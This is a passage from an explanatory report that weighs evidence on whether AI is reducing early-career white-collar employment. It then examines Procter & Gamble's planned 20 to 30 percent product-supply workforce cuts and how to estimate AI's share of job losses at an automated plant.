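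The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They disagree most about education, health care and government, where the survey shows young people's employment growing 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which accounts for some of this difference. Still, if AI is reducing the need for young office workers, it seems to be doing so at banks and consulting firms but not at hospitals and schools. Hospitals and schools may be slower to adopt AI, or the banks and consulting firms may have had problems unrelated to AI.

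*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar, an economist who worked on the payroll study, had earlier found no systematic difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI in the monthly Current Population Survey. That survey includes too few young people in each occupation to detect moderate changes.

### The mix of occupations

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for a change across the whole labor market. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk. They used an index that adds up the sizes of the changes in each occupation's share of employment and divides the total by two. If clerks fall from 10 to 8 percent of workers, care aides rise from 10 to 12 percent, and other occupations' shares stay the same, the index is 2 percentage points.

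Brookings' 2025 *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* described the labor market as broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 also found no clear effect of AI on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it hardly contradicts the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent shortfall, it would affect at most

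0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 1.1 percent of all workers.

The index would therefore move by about one percentage point at most. Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide that.

### Danish workers who use AI

Exposure scores don't measure who has adopted AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations about AI adoption and matched their answers to Danish government records through December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive.

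Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no effect on earnings or hours. Their estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent after two years. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for early-career jobs.

Early-career employment declined in Denmark, but according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason. A US study based only on exposure scores could therefore attribute to AI a decline that would have happened anyway. The Danish result doesn't prove that this happened in the United States, and the records behind it end before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own.

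Some American evidence on adoption suggests the opposite. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. These firms chose when to start using AI, unlike the firms whose contract reviews prompted them to buy Copilot. The adopters may also have been the firms that had hired too many juniors during the pandemic.

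Freelancers can lose work faster than employees because clients hire them one job at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose 24 percent.

### Recent graduates

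If employers are hiring fewer beginners, the effect should be easiest to find among new college graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, measures exposure to AI by college major. Among the most exposed new graduates, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points. Their earnings initially fell by 13 percent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries.

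Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to examine unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They found no significant increase relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

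Both studies could be right. A marketing graduate who ends up working in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed. An effect on a few majors can also be hard to see in an average over all graduates. If a fifth of graduates had the most exposed majors and their employment rate fell 5 percentage points, the rate for all graduates would fall by only 1 point. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work was more common, which suggests a cause other than AI.

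In another Census Bureau paper, L. C. Tucker used government records by age and industry to study early-career hiring. Hiring fell in industries more exposed to AI right after ChatGPT's release, but some of the decline may have started earlier, according to the *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its earlier growth. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

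The estimate compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million there would be if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 trend. The gap of 1.5 million depends heavily on that trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 even without AI, the gap would disappear. It is therefore not a count of jobs lost to AI, and the researchers say that interest rates and pandemic hiring may have contributed to it.

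They also found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the broader economy. This result fits the payroll study better than the total does, because it at least compares industries.

*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US plans to spend more than $500 million helping workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The group's stake in the subject is no reason to dismiss its figures.

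### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether other differences between occupations could explain their result. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms in the data since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) | 95% range |
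|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates should hurt occupations such as construction most, and the effect should fade once rates fall. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates came down. However, the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mainly reflect goods industries, so they may miss the effect on software companies that relied on low interest rates.

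A correction for pandemic overhiring should stop once employment returns to normal. Compared with the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference. Overhiring is a bigger problem for the count of missing jobs, which can't be checked this way.

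**Tax rules for software research.** From 2022, American companies had to spread deductions for software development over five years. A company with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developer costs could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 despite making no profit. The rule should have hurt developers of all ages but not bookkeepers or receptionists, and its effect should have eased after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in 2025. The gap persists when computer occupations are excluded, and it kept growing after the 2025 change, so the tax rule can't explain most of it.

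**Tariffs.** The large tariff increases came in 2025 and should have hurt importers and manufacturers most. In the same set of firms, the gap was already 13 points by 2024 and about 20 in mid-2026, so tariffs can't have caused most of it, though they could have contributed since then. The study doesn't adjust for tariffs. A direct test would compare firms that import heavily with similar firms that don't.

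**Offshoring of office work.** If companies were moving office jobs abroad, their foreign offices should be hiring for the same occupations, and jobs that must be done on site should be unaffected. But young workers' employment also weakened in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. This suggests that offshoring isn't the whole explanation, though ADP's American records can't show whether a company hired in India instead.

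Remote work could also reduce junior hiring without offshoring, because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI in data from online profiles and job postings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to ADP data and found the opposite. By 2025, an increase of one standard deviation in AI exposure was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point fall in the junior share of hiring since 2019. But 0.6 points of that fall had appeared by 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release.

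**Older software.** Online banking and accounting programs were replacing clerical work long before 2022. Their effect should appear as a steady decline that began earlier and affected experienced workers too. The age pattern and the timing both favor AI as the explanation, but the payroll data begin only in 2018, so they can't show earlier declines. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* found that the decline in these jobs started too early for ChatGPT to have caused all of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with an exposure score from 2018, before modern language models existed, so the scores can't distinguish language models from earlier kinds of automation. A direct test would need the dates when firms bought each program.

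Adjusting for education reduces the gap more than adjusting for any of these. Pandemic disruption may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt hiring in jobs that need degrees. But AI may affect those same jobs because it is good at what colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data don't show which explanation is true, so 9 to 18 points is a better summary than 18 alone. That range doesn't include statistical uncertainty.

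### What the robot research had

Acemoglu and Restrepo had counts of robots by industry, but most AI studies have only scores for what AI could do. ADP removes the names of firms from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't check which firms bought AI. But they found that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell most in the states that use Claude most, by about 19 percent. Those states may also have more technology companies, so a slump in that industry could produce a similar pattern.

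The robot study also used robot adoption in Europe to exclude local American reasons for buying robots. This method would be hard to apply to AI, because ChatGPT reached most rich countries at the same time and interest rates rose in many of them that year. Raymond and Dillon's contract dates are the best substitute so far, but they cover only one tool and mainly one kind of worker.

Acemoglu and Restrepo could check employment trends back to 1970. The payroll study has less than five years of data from before ChatGPT, and the pandemic disrupted more than half of that period. However, its monthly records of age, occupation and hiring can show a fall in junior hiring that census data would miss.

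### Why the scores don't suit factory work

Eloundou and her co-authors scored tasks by what language models can do with text and software. Loading a press or clearing a jam on a packing line gets a low score, even if a robot with a camera and trained software could do it. Counts of Claude conversations also miss this kind of automation, because a worker whose line runs on machine vision may never use a chatbot.

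Studies that use these scores therefore put many production workers in the comparison group. If AI-guided machines eliminated their jobs, employment in the "unexposed" group would fall, and the measured effect of AI would shrink.

The payroll study reports a gap of about 4 points among young workers in goods-producing industries between 2022 and 2024, while the government survey shows a 6-point difference in the other direction that could be due to chance. These figures mostly compare a manufacturer's or builder's office staff with its manual workers, so they don't measure what AI did on the production line. To measure that, researchers would need to know which plants installed AI-guided equipment, when, and which tasks it took over.

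## A factory case: Procter and Gamble's planned cuts

Procter & Gamble (P&G), the maker of Pampers diapers and Gillette razors, has this information about its own plants but has made little of it public. On November 19, 2026, its chief product supply officer, Luc Reynaert, told investors that P&G would cut its product-supply workforce, including contractors, by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. These workers buy materials and make, pack and ship the products. P&G plans to use more automation and some AI, and its costs are rising, so outsiders could plausibly blame the cuts on any of the three.

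### What P&G told investors

P&G wants to save up to $10 billion through higher productivity over the four fiscal years ending in 2030. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) reports that Reynaert expects savings of $1.8 billion a year by the end of the decade, partly from the smaller workforce.

The company gave no job count. *P&G to cut manufacturing and logistics workforce by up to 30%* (Sunil, 2026) cites a May 2025 filing in which P&G counted about 52,000 manufacturing employees in 35 countries. Thirty percent of that is 15,600 jobs. If we assume each job costs the company $50,000 a year, eliminating them all would save $780 million, so most of the $1.8 billion would have to come from something other than wages.

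Sunil quotes Reynaert as saying "We remain committed" to the savings and the workforce reduction, which suggests that P&G had set both targets earlier. Both are part of a program called Supply Chain 3.0. HBW Insight's *P&G Exploring AI-Based Manufacturing, Shelf Optimization With Retailers* dates the program's launch to July 2022, while Supply Chain Dive dates it to 2023.

*Procter & Gamble Wants $10 Billion in Savings and Fewer Factory Workers* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that higher prices for raw materials, energy and freight will cost P&G about $1.4 billion after tax this fiscal year. Brian Jacobsen, an investment strategist, questioned how much of the $10 billion in savings would be new efficiency and how much would only offset these costs. Andre Schulten, P&G's chief financial officer, said the main purpose was to reinvest the savings so that P&G could grow faster than its markets. But he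 had earlier said P&G wanted to speed up automation because of cost pressures, according to PYMNTS's *P&G's Tech Bet Starts Showing Up in Sales*. If costs had stayed low, P&G might have cut the same jobs a few years later.

Falling sales are a much weaker explanation for the cuts, since sales rose 4 percent in the quarter to September 2026, not counting acquisitions and currency changes. Most of the increase came from selling more products, not from higher prices, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026).

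AI seems to be a fairly small part of the supply program. MarketBeat's *Procter & Gamble Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that Schulten told investors in April 2026 that the program was not solely AI. Supply Chain Dive describes it as some AI, with the rest "more basic automation". But *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026) reports that chief executive Shailesh Jejurikar talked at the November event about using more AI to speed up the company's processes. Someone who heard about the factory cuts and the AI plans on the same day could easily conclude that AI was behind the cuts.

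### How the plan may have entered the layoff count

Blumenfeld mentions the plan in the November report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the firm that counts announced job cuts. Challenger recorded 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. It recorded 16,807 in consumer products, up from 2,304. The two increases are almost equal (14,410 and 14,503), which suggests one large consumer products company in Ohio accounts for most of both.

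P&G is the obvious candidate. Challenger may have taken the top of the company's range for worldwide cuts up to 2030 and recorded it as cuts announced in Ohio in November. The table shows how many cuts that would leave for other employers.

| Possible P&G entry | Left for the rest of Ohio | Left for the rest of consumer products |
|---|---|---|
| 15,600 (30% of 52,000) | 190 | 1,207 |
| 15,288 (30% of the June 2026 manufacturing workforce) | 502 | 1,519 |
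| 15,000 (top of Sellers's rough estimate) | 790 | 1,807 |
| *All employers, November 2025* | *1,380* | *2,304* |

All three entries fit within both totals, but they leave few cuts for the rest of Ohio, so the true entry may have been somewhat smaller.

P&G probably could not eliminate 15,000 jobs in the United States. According to its *Form 10-K* (2026), P&G had about 104,000 employees in June 2026, and 28 percent of them, or about 29,000, were in the United States. Even if all of them worked in product supply, a 30 percent cut would eliminate only 8,700 jobs. If manufacturing's share of the workforce is the same in the United States as worldwide, P&G has about 14,300 American factory employees, and a 30 percent cut would eliminate 4,300 jobs over four years. Including contractors would raise these numbers, but probably not to 15,000.

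Challenger describes its totals as cuts announced by "U.S.-based employers", so its definition allows it to include foreign jobs. But anyone who compares its November total with American employment data would then be looking for thousands of layoffs that will happen in other countries, or years later.

Challenger's AI count also depends on the reason it recorded for P&G's cuts. If it counted 15,600 cuts under AI, P&G accounted for 74 percent of November's AI total and 11 percent of the total for the year so far. Challenger could instead have put the plan under economic conditions or technological updates, a separate category that it used in 2025. All of this is inferred from totals, and Challenger's own entry for P&G would show which category it used.

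### What AI adds to an automated plant

Diaper lines were highly automated long before they used any AI. Machines unroll the materials, form the absorbent core, glue and cut the layers, and fold and pack hundreds of diapers a minute. People load materials, check quality, clear jams, repair the machines and move pallets. AI can take over some of this work.

In older inspection systems, a camera measures each product against limits an engineer has set. It might reject a diaper if a tab is more than three millimeters out of place. This works well for defects the engineer can define in advance. A learned system trains on thousands of pictures of good and bad diapers, so it can also catch irregular stains or wrinkles. P&G's *Productivity to Fuel Growth and Value Creation* describes cameras on many of the company's production lines that use "advanced algorithms" to check quality, a phrase that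 could refer to either kind of system.

AI can also guide robots, so that an arm can find cartons in an untidy pile without anyone lining them up first. A model trained on vibration and temperature records can estimate which bearing is about to fail, so mechanics don't have to replace every bearing on a fixed schedule. Planners have used scheduling software for decades, but machine-learning forecasts can help them match production to demand with less manual adjustment.

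Some of these technologies could help a line run with nobody present. In 2024 P&G's Gillette plant in Berlin ran for four hours overnight without technicians on site, according to Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026). Supply Chain Dive reports that Berlin was one of nine pilots, and that Schulten put the productivity gain from each automated shift at 15 to 60 percent. Fixed automation can handle most of the work on such a shift if workers load enough material before they leave. Learned inspection could reduce the risk by stopping the line when defects start to appear.

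Unattended shifts of this length would not be enough alone to reach P&G's target. If a line runs all day and night with the same size of crew, four hours a day without a crew would reduce its labor by about 17 percent. P&G would have to run every line unattended for 4.8 to 7.2 hours a day to cut labor by 20 to 30 percent this way.

Warehouses probably account for much of the rest. Sunil reports that P&G has opened 15 facilities with no on-site staff and plans to extend this approach across its logistics network. Supply Chain Dive describes equipment that loads and unloads goods in unstaffed warehouses, and storage systems that fit 50 percent more into the same space. Companies have used automatic cranes and guided vehicles in warehouses for decades, so this part of the plan may need little or no AI.

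An unattended shift doesn't have to lead to layoffs either. PYMNTS reports that P&G is retraining people who used to work overnight.

### AI and robots in American factories

A Census Bureau survey found that fewer than 6 percent of American firms used AI in 2017. Those firms employed about 18 percent of workers, because large firms were much more likely to use AI. By late 2025, about 18 percent of firms reported using it, after the bureau had broadened its question to cover any business function. A manufacturer whose sales staff use a chatbot would count, so this figure is a poor measure of AI use on production lines.

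Kristina McElheran and three co-authors studied production more directly in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They found that AI reduced productivity and profits at first, especially at older businesses. Companies that had adopted it before 2017 and survived grew faster later. Adopting AI also led manufacturers to cut workers and buy more industrial robots. If a company buys a robot because AI has made robots more useful to it, AI is partly responsible for the jobs lost to that robot, even if the robot itself doesn't use machine learning. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they are better evidence about P&G's kind of AI than about language models.

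American companies installed about 34,200 industrial robots in 2024, 9 percent fewer than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Car companies bought about 40 percent of them. These totals don't separate robots that use AI from those that repeat a fixed program.

Car companies are also testing humanoid robots, which can work in spaces designed for people. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, robots made by the company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. One full-time worker would work that many hours in about eight months. The trial is good evidence that humanoids can do a repetitive factory task, but not that they have displaced many people.

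In January 2026 Hyundai announced that Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, would start work at its Georgia plant in 2028, at first sorting parts for assembly. Hyundai's union in South Korea said no robot would enter a workplace without its agreement. It also worried that moving production to Georgia would leave Korean plants short of work. If that happens, Korean autoworkers could lose work to both automation and relocation through the same investment, as engine workers at Ford's River Rouge complex did in the 1950s. Workers at the Georgia plant had no union to make a similar demand.

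### Working out AI's share at one plant

Suppose a plant like P&G's shrinks from 500 workers in 2026 to 375 in 2030, and an investigator can see all of the company's records.

The investigator should first find out when each technology arrived, because it can't have caused job losses that came before it. P&G's supply program probably began before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In June 2022, P&G and Microsoft also announced that they would connect data from more than 100 P&G plants and use machine learning to improve quality and maintenance. A fall in employment after ChatGPT's release would therefore not be evidence that language models caused it.

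The next step is to list the work that disappeared and what replaced it, as shown below for the 125 jobs lost at this invented plant.

| Work | Jobs lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and moving pallets | 50 | Automated warehouse without AI |
| Checking products | 20 | Learned inspection |
| Running lines overnight | 35 | Automatic feeding equipment together with learned inspection |
| Making one product | 20 | Move to another plant |

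Without AI, the plant would have kept 55 jobs, those of its inspectors and night crews. Without the other new equipment, it would have kept 85, those of its warehouse workers and night crews. Both numbers include the 35 night jobs, because replacing the night crews took both technologies. AI's share of the 125 lost jobs is therefore 16 percent if we count only the jobs it replaced by itself, and 44 percent if we also count the night jobs.

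The higher figure is right only if people would otherwise have kept doing all the inspection. If the company would have bought an older camera system anyway, and that system could have replaced 10 of the 20 inspectors, AI's effect falls from 55 jobs to 45. Companies usually approve large equipment purchases based on written proposals that estimate the labor savings and compare alternatives. Proposals from before the company considered AI would be the best evidence of what it would have bought.

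A comparison of plants can check this result. If employment falls 25 percent at plants with learned inspection and 16 percent at similar plants without it, the difference of 9 percentage points implies that learned inspection accounts for the loss of 45 of the 500 jobs. But a company may install new technology first at plants where wages are high or where it already planned to cut jobs. A fairer comparison would use the dates when each line was due for an overhaul, much as Raymond and Dillon used the dates of software contract reviews.

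Moving production between plants could distort the comparison. If the company moves a product from a plant without AI to one with it, the first plant loses jobs and the second gains them, so AI appears to have eliminated fewer jobs than it did. P&G may well move production in this way. P&G (2025) described "right-sizing and right-locating production" as part of a restructuring that also included up to 7,000 office job cuts, and Sunil reports that the company has withdrawn its manufacturing from Pakistan and Bangladesh. The investigator should follow each product as well as each plant.

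An accounting split for the whole company would be less helpful. If P&G's output keeps growing while its workforce shrinks, the split will attribute all the job losses to higher productivity, however much AI contributed.

P&G might also reach its target without laying anyone off. Its workforce would have to shrink by 5.4 percent a year to be 20 percent smaller after four years, or by 8.5 percent a year to be 30 percent smaller. If that many people retire or quit and P&G replaces none of them, the people who lose out are those it would otherwise have hired, as happened when German factories bought robots. Business Quarter reports that P&G has not said whether its plan will lead to redundancies at its British plants.

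Even a complete investigation of P&G would miss jobs lost at other companies. Ehsan expects P&G's rivals to face pressure to match its costs or lose some of their freedom to set prices. A rival that closed a plant as a result could truthfully blame competition, as the integrated steel mills could when minimills took their customers.

### What outsiders can check

| Question | Public information | Information P&G holds |
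|---|---|---|
| When did the technology arrive? | Approximate launch of the program, the Berlin trial | Installation dates for each line |
| Which tasks did it replace? | General descriptions | Staffing plans before and after |
| Which plants lost jobs? | Company-wide totals | Employees and contractors at each plant |
| Did production move? | Sales growth, withdrawals from some countries | Output of each product at each plant |
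| How did people leave? | Total employment each June | Layoffs, retirements and resignations at each plant |
| What would P&G have bought without AI? | Overall savings targets | Investment proposals and rejected alternatives |

P&G's annual filings will give a rough idea of its progress. The company had about 51,000 manufacturing employees in June 2026, only slightly fewer than the 52,000 in the 2025 filing, so most of the factory cuts are probably still to come. The target also covers contractors, who are left out of these figures. If P&G replaced contractors with machines and kept its own employees, it could get closer to the target without changing the published number.

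Local rules may reveal more about the cuts. P&G has a paper products plant in Oxnard, California, and would have to file a notice under SB 951 if automation caused a mass layoff there. It would not have to file one if it simply stopped replacing people who left. German law entitles the works council at P&G's Berlin plant to information about major changes that could harm employees.
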